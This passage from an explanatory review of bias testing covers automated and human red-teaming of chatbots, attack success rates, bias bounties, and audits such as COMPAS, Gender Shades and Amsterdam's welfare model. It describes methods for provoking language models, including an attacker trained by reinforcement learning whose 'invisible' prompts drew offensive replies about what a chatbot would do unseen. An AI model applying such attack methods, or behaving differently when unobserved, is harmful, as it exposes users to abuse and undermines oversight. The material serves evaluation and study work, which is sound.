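People also disagree about what counts as a failure. If a tester gets a system to reveal a secret password, everyone can agree that something went wrong. But if a chatbot writes a story with a racist character, some readers will object to the stereotypes and others will see a story about racism.

If bias means a difference in how a system treats groups, a red team has to use the same provocation for several groups and compare the replies. A single reply that everyone finds offensive may reveal a serious fault, but it isn't evidence of bias, because the chatbot may insult all groups equally.

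### A language model as the attacker

Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, built a comparison of this kind and used a language model to do most of the writing. They tested a chatbot based on DeepMind's Gopher model. They started with 20 offensive questions that people had written for an earlier dataset, and turned each into a template by replacing the group with a placeholder. They then showed the attacking model five templates at a time and asked for more, until they had 100,000. They collected 10,000 group names in much the same way, starting from a list of 31 based largely on US anti-discrimination law.

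A program then inserted the group names into the templates and sent the questions to the chatbot. Perez and colleagues had trained a smaller model, a classifier, to recognise offensive language, and they used it to score the replies. For each group, they calculated the share of replies that the classifier marked as offensive.

The chatbot was often offensive about white men, "cis white women" and "Caucasians", and mostly favourable about Jains, Sufi Muslims and people with strong moral values. A team that tested only minorities, expecting prejudice against them, would have missed this. Perez and colleagues suspected that the cause was the chatbot's standing instructions, which seemed to make it favour minorities whose values matched the instructions. Rewriting the instructions and repeating the test would be a way to check this.

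The classifier is the weakest part of the design. Its input included the question as well as the reply, so it also included the name of the group. If the classifier had learned to associate some names with offensive language, it could have produced a gap by itself. As a negative control, the tester could swap the group names in a set of questions and replies and score them again. Any difference in the scores would come from the classifier.

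With 10,000 groups, some will also end up at the top or bottom of the list by chance, especially if each is tested with only a few questions. The extreme groups are therefore leads to follow up with new questions. Perez and colleagues recommend that people review these groups, partly because the attacking model's list included "people who like brunch" and gnomes.

### What an attack success rate measures

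Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of their inputs that draw out the unwanted behaviour. This rate depends as much on the attacker as on the system under attack.

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot for offensive replies in general, rather than offensive replies about a particular group. An attacking model first wrote half a million questions of the sort one might ask a stranger, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a question provoked an offensive reply. In the most aggressive version, the rate rose above 40%, although the chatbot had not changed. By then 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", which worked because the chatbot tended to say objectionable things about what it would do if nobody could see it.

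Neither figure measures how often users would receive an offensive reply. Suppose one message in 10,000 from real users resembles the trained attacker's questions, and 40% of those messages draw an offensive reply. This weakness would produce four offensive replies per 100,000 messages. If one message in 100 did, it would produce 400, although the attack success rate is 40% in both cases. One correctly judged hit proves that the behaviour exists, but estimating how common it is requires a sample of real use.

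A low rate of offensive replies is just as easy to misread. If Perez and colleagues had stopped after the first half million questions, they could have reported that more than 96% of replies were inoffensive without knowing how badly the chatbot would do against a better attacker.

As with an audit, a tester can judge an attacker by trying it on a system with a known fault, such as an old chatbot with a record of sexist replies. If the attacker rarely succeeds against the old chatbot, a low success rate against a new one is weak evidence that the new one is less sexist.

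Zollo and colleagues found that the choice of attacker can reverse a ranking of chatbots. They followed the template method with seven attacking models, each of which wrote 1,000 hostile questions. A program inserted "women" into every question and sent it to four chatbots. Across the seven attackers, Llama-3-8B looked the most easily provoked into toxic replies about women, but when Mistral-7B wrote the questions, Llama-3-8B looked the least easily provoked. A developer who had used only Mistral-7B, a reasonable choice at the time, could have released the worst of the four models as the fairest. Zollo and colleagues recommend using several attackers and considering all the results together.

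Several details of the experiment make the scores hard to interpret as bias. Zollo and colleagues inserted only one group, so a chatbot that was equally rude about men and women would have scored as badly as one that was rude only about women. They also gave the chatbots permission to be negative. Finally, they tuned each attacker's settings by hand to make its questions more harmful, so the differences between attackers partly reflect the tuning.

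The scoring may have favoured short answers. A program rated each sentence of a reply for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the attack counted as a success if the worst sentence reached 0.2. A chatbot that writes 20 sentences has more chances to reach that score than one that writes two. This doesn't weaken the main point that a reasonable-looking choice by the tester changed which model came out best.

Zollo and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B did worse than the larger Gemma-2-9B on single questions but better in conversations. This reversal is less certain, because Gemma-2-9B had written all the earlier answers in the conversations. The larger model was therefore continuing its own conversation while the smaller one was continuing another model's, which could have affected the comparison. A fairer test would let each model write its own earlier answers.

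Perez and colleagues let their chatbot write its own replies in 4,000 conversations for each method of attack. When the attacker tried to provoke it, the chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive as the conversation went on. A test that stops after one question would miss this change.

Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rankings don't help anyone choose a chatbot today. The problem of choosing an attacker remains, because a newer attacker will also write questions that suit some targets better than others.

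### Whether AI testers try to prove themselves wrong

An automated red team might also share the habit of Wason's students, who mostly tried sets of numbers that fitted their own guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a version of Wason's task, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. Each game began with three numbers that fitted several possible rules. The model then had 45 turns, and in each one it guessed the rule, proposed three new numbers and learned whether they fitted the actual rule.

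All eleven models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess. Depending on the model, 12% to 42% of proposals went against it. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those that tested against their own guesses more often tended to do better.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists developed for people. One told the model to pick a property of its last set of numbers and try the opposite. The other asked it to find two rules, "DAX" and "MED", as in the version of Wason's task that people find easier. According to the paper's summary, such instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the results for the six models that reason at length before answering. Among the other five, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first instruction and fell to 13% with the second.

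Better reasoning did not always lead to more attempts to find contrary evidence. When the researchers turned on extended reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but the share of its proposals that went against its own guess fell from a third to an eighth.

Klayman and Ha pointed out that testing what one expects is a mistake only in some situations. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) took this into account in *FALSIFYBENCH*, which gave 12 models 100 games with words instead of numbers. A model might see a bat, a bird and a tarsier (a small primate), guess "vertebrates", and have to discover that the rule was "animals". They also checked how the guess in each turn related to the true rule. For nearly every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half the turns, the same kind of mistake that Wason's students made.

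The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded in 75% of games, and models that mostly tested examples that fit their own guesses did worse (a correlation of −0.78). Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the games to produce guesses that were too narrow, so their results can't show that looking for contrary evidence is always better.

Neither study tested for bias, but the habit could mislead a red team. Suppose a chatbot is hostile to all religious people, and the attacking model starts with the hypothesis that the chatbot is prejudiced specifically against Muslims. If all the attacking model's prompts are about Muslims, it will get hostile replies and wrongly report that the prejudice is specific to them.

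A developer can prevent this without relying on the attacking model's reasoning by having the program insert other groups into every question that succeeds, as Perez and colleagues' templates allow. The attacker's rewards also matter. The attacker that kept asking about invisibility did so because its training rewarded it for provoking the chatbot and not for finding where the chatbot behaved well, rather than because it had a belief to protect.

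### People as red teamers

Human red-teamers can recognise insults that a classifier would miss, but they also tend to return to subjects they know and attacks that have already worked. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to counter this by giving red-teamers randomly generated assignments. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a commercial language model. Each assignment specified which rule to make the model break (such as the one against hate speech), how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment also specified a group defined by race, gender or both.

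Two people then judged each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken" and explained why. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. When the assignment named a group, the judges normally belonged to it, but the researchers also had outsiders judge some of these conversations.

Members of the group decided that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The outsiders' overall figure is unclear. The paper reports 30% in its text and 39% in its results table, but the same table lists 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, so the overall figure should also be about 41%. The real gap is therefore probably about four percentage points. It comes mainly from hate speech, where members found a broken rule in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44%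 and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The explanations are more informative than the percentages. Members of a group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to disagree with a user's prejudiced remark. Judges also disagreed about fiction, and about whether to blame the model when the user had tricked it. Agreement across all the rules was 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A red team that keeps only the majority verdict loses the explanations, which a developer needs to know which complaints a fix should address.

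Weidinger and colleagues also report that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Because they assigned the groups at random, this result allows a comparison between groups, which the test with only "women" did not. But they matched judges to groups, so women of colour mostly judged the conversations about women of colour, and white men mostly judged those about white men. If white men are slower to object to stereotypes about themselves, the gap would appear even if the model behaved the same way towards both groups. One mixed panel judging a sample of all the conversations would separate the two explanations.

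Half the attacks on each group came from its own members and half from outsiders, and the members were not significantly more successful. That result is relevant to *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a South Korean study of 20 students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, whom many Koreans look down on as less able. Each participant spent about 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express this prejudice.

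The participants made 82 attempts. By their own judgement, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were unclear. Many participants drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, asked for a conversation between parents who didn't want a tutor from a regional university. The participants believed that outsiders could not have asked such searching questions, but Kim and colleagues had no outsiders to compare them with. Weidinger and colleagues did compare group members with outsiders, and found no clear advantage for the members. The two studies covered different groups and countries, so the question is still open. So far, there is better evidence for having members of a group judge replies than for having them write the attacks.

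The 63% success rate is also hard to interpret as bias. In 37 of the attempts, participants asked the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and some people would say that a chatbot that does so is only following instructions. Participants also did not ask it to mock graduates of Seoul's universities in the same way, so the attempts don't show whether it was more likely to insult one group than the other.

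The work was hard on the participants. Their distress and negative feelings rose sharply, they became more conscious of the stigma, and their regard for their own group fell. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or feelings of shame. One participant said of the chatbot's replies, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

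Participants also benefited. They took pride in successful attacks even when the replies hurt, and several felt they were protecting other people like them. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. Some found it comforting when the chatbot refused to insult them.

Kim and colleagues surveyed the participants' feelings just before and just after the task, so they couldn't tell how long any change lasted. They also had no comparison group, so part of the change might have come from spending 45 minutes thinking about a painful subject rather than from using the chatbot. But they had excluded volunteers with certain symptoms of trauma, watched for distress during the sessions and offered free counselling. A company that took fewer precautions could do more harm. Companies could reduce the burden by having other people or a program write the attacks and asking members of the group only to judge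 the replies, though reading insults is unpleasant too.

### Public exercises and bias bounties

Some organisers let almost anyone take part. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute sessions at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Majumdar and colleagues call it the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Participants earned points for completing challenges, some of which concerned bias.

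Weidinger and colleagues later compared a sample of those conversations with samples from their own study, from an earlier red-teaming exercise by Anthropic, and from ordinary use in which users had flagged something undesirable. They sorted all the conversations into 20 clusters by topic. The table combines the three clusters about prejudice, which they labelled gender and race bias, racism, and demographic hate.

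| Source of the conversations | Number in the sample | Share in the three clusters about prejudice | Largest single cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues' random assignments | 3,976 | 51% | Gender and race bias |
| Anthropic's exercise | 3,767 | 15% | Requests for help with malicious acts |
| DEF CON 2023 | 3,883 | 7% | AI training, and refusals to answer |
| Ordinary use, flagged by users | 3,165 | 6% | Advice and recommendations |

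Weidinger and colleagues told many of their red-teamers to attack particular groups, so their high share is not surprising. The DEF CON figure is more useful as a warning, because other large clusters there concerned passwords, personal data and mathematics. A model could finish such an exercise with few reports of bias because most participants were looking for something else. Anyone who reports the result should therefore say how many attempts concerned bias and which groups they covered.

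Users flag only the bias they can see, so the 6% from ordinary use doesn't mean that bias is a minor problem. Someone who gets worse career advice because of their name has no way of knowing what the chatbot told other people, so that kind of bias shows up only when somebody compares the answers.

In 2021, Twitter ran a public contest at DEF CON that it called a bias bounty. Companies had long paid outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting security flaws, and Twitter offered prizes of up to $3,500 for showing how its image-cropping algorithm could cause harm. The algorithm predicted which part of a photograph people would look at first and cropped the picture around it. Users had complained that it preferred white faces, and Twitter's researchers had compared its treatment of people by race and gender. The company published the code and a scoring guide whose criteria included the kind of harm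 and how many people it might affect.

The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them gradually to see which changes raised the algorithm's score. Faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned tended to score higher. Another entrant showed that the algorithm favoured Latin script over Arabic. Outsiders thus found biases involving age, weight and script, which Twitter's own comparison had not covered. Because each altered face could be compared with its original, Kulynych's method was close to a matched-input test and gave stronger evidence of bias than a collection of badly cropped photographs would have.

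Publishing the code made this possible. Entrants who could only upload photographs would have seen where the algorithm cropped them but not the scores behind its choices, so small preferences would have been harder to detect.

A bounty creates the same one-sided incentive as training an attacker on its successes. It pays people who find bias, but not those who look just as hard and find none, or who show that a reported bias disappears with a new set of photographs. A company could partly correct this by offering a second prize to anyone who tries to reproduce the winning entries, whether or not they succeed.

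## Audits of systems in use

Auditors of a system in use work from its real decisions, whereas a red team makes up its inputs. Sometimes the auditors also know what happened to people afterwards. The best-known audit of this kind led to a public argument in which a newsroom and a software company drew opposite conclusions from almost the same figures.

### ProPublica and Northpointe

COMPAS is software that gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 after they answer a questionnaire. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Coston later tested the score against race and youth.

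For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reporters matched two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' later criminal records. They counted defendants as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and they counted every score above 4 as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
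| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk rating | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk rating, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk rating, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a higher-risk rating | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed that COMPAS's errors differed by race. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk (the false positive rates). The opposite error, a low rating for someone with a new arrest, was more common for white defendants.

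Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, instead asked what share of the people with a higher-risk rating were later arrested again. The share was similar for Black and white defendants, a standard called predictive parity. *Response to ProPublica*, on the website of the company, now called Equivant, maintains that the score is equally accurate for both groups. Northpointe regarded the unequal errors as a natural result of applying an unbiased score to groups whose scores are distributed differently.

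In its answer, ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system could be unbiased from a sentencing judge's perspective and biased from a defendant's. ProPublica confused these two standards in the same answer when it wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of the Black defendants it rated higher risk. The correct figure is 37%, against 41% for white defendants. The 45% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk.

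Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, then reanalysed ProPublica's data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They found that COMPAS ranked Black and white defendants about equally well, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69. Defendants with the same rating also had similar rearrest rates. Among those rated high, police rearrested 75% of Black defendants and 73% of white ones. The finding of no bias rests partly on a non-significant effect of race, but with 5,278 people and an estimate close to zero, a large effect is unlikely.

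Flores and colleagues fairly criticized ProPublica for treating a result with a p-value of 0.0578 as proof that Northpointe's score worked differently by race. Other criticisms were weaker. They objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high ratings, and showed that counting only high ratings as "higher risk" lowered the false positive rates to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. But this increased the ratio between the two rates from about two to nearly three. They also objected that Northpointe had designed the scale for people on probation or parole, but Broward County was using it on defendants awaiting trial, so an audit of the system in use had to test it on them.

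*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data had raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, but it distorted the share of higher-risk defendants who were rearrested, which is the kind of figure Northpointe's defence relied on.

### Why the two standards conflict

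In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that a score can't meet both standards when the groups have different base rates (the share of people who reoffend). The only exceptions are trivial, such as a score that produces no false positives.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 100 people each. Fifty people in group A will reoffend, and 20 in group B. In each group, a tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and two-thirds of everyone it flags reoffend.

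| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 40 | 16 |
| Everyone with a flag | 60 | 24 |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get one as a similar person in group B, which is what ProPublica objected to. Chouldechova gives the general formula, where *p* is the base rate, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses:

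False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

The false positive rate is 1 × ½ × 0.8, or 40%, for group A and ¼ × ½ × 0.8, or 10%, for group B. If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ because *p* differs.

A developer could equalise the error rates instead. Suppose the tool flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups. In group A it flags 40 reoffenders and 10 others, so 80% of the people it flags reoffend. In group B it flags 16 reoffenders and 16 others, so only half of them reoffend. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

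The developer could also keep two-thirds of group A's flags correct and lower the group's false positive rate to 10%. That allows five wrong flags and therefore only ten right ones, so the tool would miss 40 of the 50 reoffenders. Chouldechova calculated from the COMPAS data that matching the white false positive rate in this way would raise the miss rate for Black defendants to about 70%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They first required calibration, which means that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% should reoffend, and similarly for every other score. They also required the average score of reoffenders to be the same in both groups, and likewise for non-reoffenders.

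The proof uses the fact that, if scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. Call the average score of reoffenders *x* and that of everyone else *y*, so that *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. In group A, where *p* is a half, this gives *y* = 1 − *x*. In group B, where *p* is a fifth, it gives *y* = (1 − *x*)/4. Both equations can hold for the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, meaning that the tool predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

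### What the argument settled

These proofs make ProPublica's main finding less informative than it looked. Suppose COMPAS had caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the same share of its higher-risk ratings had been correct, with both shares equal to the averages for all defendants. The difference in reoffending rates alone would then have produced false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones. The real rates were 45% and 23%, so most of the gap would be expected from a score of this accuracy that met Northpointe's standard.

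Meeting Northpointe's standard doesn't show that a score is unbiased either. A developer could give everyone in group A a score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 20%. If those are the groups' actual reoffending rates, the scores are perfectly calibrated, yet they depend only on a person's group. Flores and colleagues' comparison of rankings within each group would detect this, because the scores would rank people in the same group no better than chance.

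Some narrow claims about COMPAS did get a proper test. ProPublica's figures refute the claim that COMPAS makes each type of error equally often for Black and white defendants, but Northpointe never claimed that. Northpointe's claim that a given rating means about the same for both groups mostly survived testing. Whether COMPAS is biased depends on the standard used, and the two sides had not agreed on one before they looked at the results.

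The choice of standard affects people's lives. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of anyone with a higher-risk rating. At the false positive rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. If the rating led to drug treatment instead of prison, the same gap might benefit Black defendants.

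The Broward records also can't show how much of the difference in base rates reflects a difference in actual crime. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. In the example above, group B might contain 50 reoffenders, of whom police caught 20. The records would look the same, and a tool that seemed to treat the groups alike would be rating group B far too leniently.

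ProPublica did not compare COMPAS with judges who decide without it. Flores and colleagues worried that courts would drop such tools and return to unaided judgement, which could be more biased. Their reanalysis didn't test that possibility.

### Comparing cost with illness

The COMPAS argument was about how to compare errors, but in another case the problem was what the system predicted. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm scored patients by predicting how much their health care would cost.

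*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. A developer who compared its predictions with actual costs would therefore have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared its scores with patients' health and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

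The disparity arose because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so an accurate forecast of spending underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting it would raise the percentage of patients receiving extra help who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This was a severe test of the claim that the score measured need. If the claim had been true, Black and white patients with the same score would have been about equally ill. Illness records are imperfect because people with less access to doctors get fewer diagnoses, but that would make Black patients look healthier than they are, so the real gap in illness may be larger than the records show. NIHCM's *Research Insights* adds that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes than white patients with the same predicted risk.

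Obermeyer and colleagues could examine the cause because they had unusually good access to the algorithm. Auditors who see only a system's decisions can find a disparity but often have to guess at the reason. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain the general problem in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Different causal accounts can fit the same data, so choosing between them also takes experiments or expert knowledge.

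The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in records of more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted chronic illness as well as cost, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The new version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, though NIHCM's summary gives 84%. This change was close to an experiment, and because it removed most of the disparity, it is reasonable to conclude that the original target had caused it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's check reduces this concern for this product but provides little evidence about others.

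Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use the case to argue that auditors often start too late. If an institution has already decided to predict cost, an audit of how well it does so may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and who can challenge the choice. Asking those questions might have exposed the use of cost as a proxy for need, but measuring the harm required the comparison with illness.

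### Gender Shades and its follow-up

An overall average can hide a fault, just as a badly chosen target can. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The usual test collections were mostly light-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were right between 88% and 94% of the time overall on these photographs.

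They compared the results by sex and skin tone together. Every program was wrong about fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Comparing by sex alone or skin tone alone would have made the problem look smaller.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions and added two companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

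| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit improved, and in the follow-up they all did better than Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. This suggests public criticism helped. But there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so we can't tell whether they had been improving at the same rate from a worse start.

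Raji and Buolamwini also reused the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its program to that kind of picture without fixing it for everyone. A new collection of faces would have tested for this. Both audits tested programs that guess a person's sex, so they don't show how often police software picks out the wrong person.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

A developer can also repair one bias and then find another. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw (2025) examined Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. Before using it, the city tested it for bias by nationality, sex and other characteristics. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers nearly eliminated that gap by giving some training cases more weight than others.

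The city then piloted the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women more often than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

The pilot was a good disconfirmatory test because it was able to reveal that the repair had failed, and it did. One likely reason for the failure is that the developers had trained the model on past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases because something looked suspicious, so a model that treated the groups equally in those cases might not do so among all applicants. Chance may also have affected the result, because a short pilot produces few wrong flags in each group.

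Even a pilot leaves many outcomes unknown. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 applications, and investigators find a real problem in 40. The city knows that 60 flags were wrong, but it doesn't know which of the other 900 applications have problems. It therefore can't calculate how many problems the model missed, or the false positive rate, which requires the total number of applicants with nothing wrong. The city could estimate both by investigating a random sample of the other 900, but this would burden people whom nobody suspects.

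### Audits without the owner's help

Amsterdam gave journalists access to its model, but many owners refuse such access. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* uses "adversarial audit" for an investigation by outsiders who have little access to the system. Such an audit doesn't have to be hostile. The outsiders may be journalists, researchers or people the system affects. They can start only once the system is in use and has visible effects.

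According to the guide, auditors can collect evidence by gathering a website's output automatically, creating fake accounts that differ in one respect, asking real users to donate their results, or interviewing the people affected. They first study how the system works and which groups it could harm, partly to avoid testing only for the biases everyone already suspects. When Eticas examined facial recognition in insurance, it found plenty of earlier research on women and people of colour but no tests on people with visible disabilities.

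Eticas Foundation says these audits don't aim for a conclusive assessment of the whole system. Its work on VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the danger facing women who report violence by a partner, shows why. Eticas couldn't get the system's database, but it found a public record of homicide victims that included women killed by their partners, and it reached survivors through a charity.

Records of the worst outcomes can reveal serious failures, but they are a poor guide to how well a system works. Imagine that a system rates 90,000 women as low risk and 10,000 as high risk. Partners kill one in 10,000 of the low-risk group and five in 10,000 of the high-risk group, which makes nine deaths in the first and five in the second. Most of the victims had a low rating, even though the women rated high risk were five times as likely to be killed. An auditor who saw only the 14 deaths might conclude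 that the ratings were misleading.

The same problem affects claims of bias. If most of the victims with low ratings were immigrants, the system might be underrating the danger to immigrants, or immigrants might make up most of the women with low ratings. To tell the difference, the auditor would need the ratings of women who survived. Even so, the deaths would be a good reason to demand the full records.

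### Testing software for one defendant

Prosecutors in the United States use software to judge, for example, whether a defendant's DNA is in a mixed sample from a crime scene. Defence lawyers need to know whether such a program is reliable for their particular client. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual validation studies can't show this.

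Suppose a study covers 900 samples that each contain two people's DNA and 100 that each contain five people's. The program is right about 98% of the first group and 60% of the second, so its overall accuracy is 94%. A jury told only the overall figure would be badly misled if the sample in the case contained five people's DNA.

The developers may also have an interest in the result. Abebe and colleagues note that the chief executive of the company that makes TrueAllele, a DNA program, co-authored seven of the eight validation studies listed in a review. But they point out that an independent study can also use the wrong samples.

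They propose that the defence choose the test conditions. The lawyers would pick features of the case that could affect accuracy, such as the number of people in the mixture, the amount of DNA and the laboratory's equipment, and collect test samples that share one or more of those features. They could also test the program on a particular demographic group, which would make this a test for bias. The defence would also choose the measure of performance and the pass mark, and the program would have to pass on every set of samples.

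The defence could, however, keep trying sets until the program failed one. More than 20 factors affect these DNA programs, and even 20 factors form 190 pairs, so a sound program would probably fail somewhere by chance. Abebe and colleagues recognise that too many narrow tests would rule out all statistical software. They rely partly on the rules of evidence, under which the prosecution could ask a judge to exclude tests that are irrelevant to the case. It would also help if the lawyers preregistered their sets.

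The program would also fail the check if too few samples matched the case for a reliable estimate. This rule suits a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove its case, though it might be unreasonable for a product recommendation. The proposal still needs to be tested in practice, and it depends on courts giving the defence a working copy of the software, which they often don't.

### When auditors see a different system

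An auditor can choose good cases and apply the right standard but still get the wrong answer if the system's owner treats auditors differently from users. For example, a hiring company could recognise a regulator's test applications and send them to a fairer version of its tool. The company would then know that the test result doesn't describe its product, whereas a developer who engages in d-hacking may sincerely believe the result.

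In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study how an auditor could detect this. They point out that regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, which gives the owner time to prepare. They also mention that researchers have found discrepancies in data and systems that Meta let them access, although such discrepancies can have innocent causes.

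They propose that the auditor include cases whose correct answers it already knows. Suppose an auditor has applications from 100 men and 100 women, and by the employer's own criteria 60 of the men and 40 of the women should pass. The tool used on ordinary applicants gets 180 of the 200 right, and also passes 60 men and 40 women. To make the pass rates look equal, the company has to change at least 20 answers. If it changes 20 that were right, only 160 are still right. An auditor who knows that good tools of this kind get about 180 right has reason to suspect that the company changed its answers for the audit.

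The auditor has to keep the known answers secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an owner who knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. A public dataset is therefore a poor source of known answers.

The method also fails if the correct answers in the auditor's cases show no gap between the groups. If 50 men and 50 women deserve to pass, a biased company that evens out its answers will tend to make them more accurate, so the auditor has no sign of manipulation to look for.

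Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such audits on photographs of celebrities and on US census data about employment, with between 100 and 5,000 test cases. They assumed the worst for the auditor, namely that the owner receives all the cases at once and knows they come from an audit. In some simulations, the owner could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. On the easy task of recognising whether someone was smiling, more test cases eventually left the owner almost no room to cheat. On the harder tasks, the owner could still hide some unfairness even from an auditor with thousands of cases, because models that haven't been manipulated also make many mistakes on these tasks and a few deliberate ones don't stand out.

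A low score on the known cases doesn't prove dishonesty, because the tool may just be inaccurate. The auditor can check more directly by sending some of the same applications through ordinary users' accounts and comparing the answers. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same input, a single mismatch shows that the two versions differ. With a chatbot, the auditor has to repeat each question many times through both routes.

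## What testers do in practice and what rules require

An auditor who finds a fault, or catches a company hiding one, still needs somebody to act on the finding, such as a colleague who can insist on a change or a regulator with a law to enforce.

### How people build red-team tests

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse the collections of hostile prompts that red teams try on language models. They found participants through public datasets that other researchers often downloaded or cited. The interviewers asked participants to explain specific choices in their own published work, which made it harder for them to describe an ideal instead of what really happened. Fifteen were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science.

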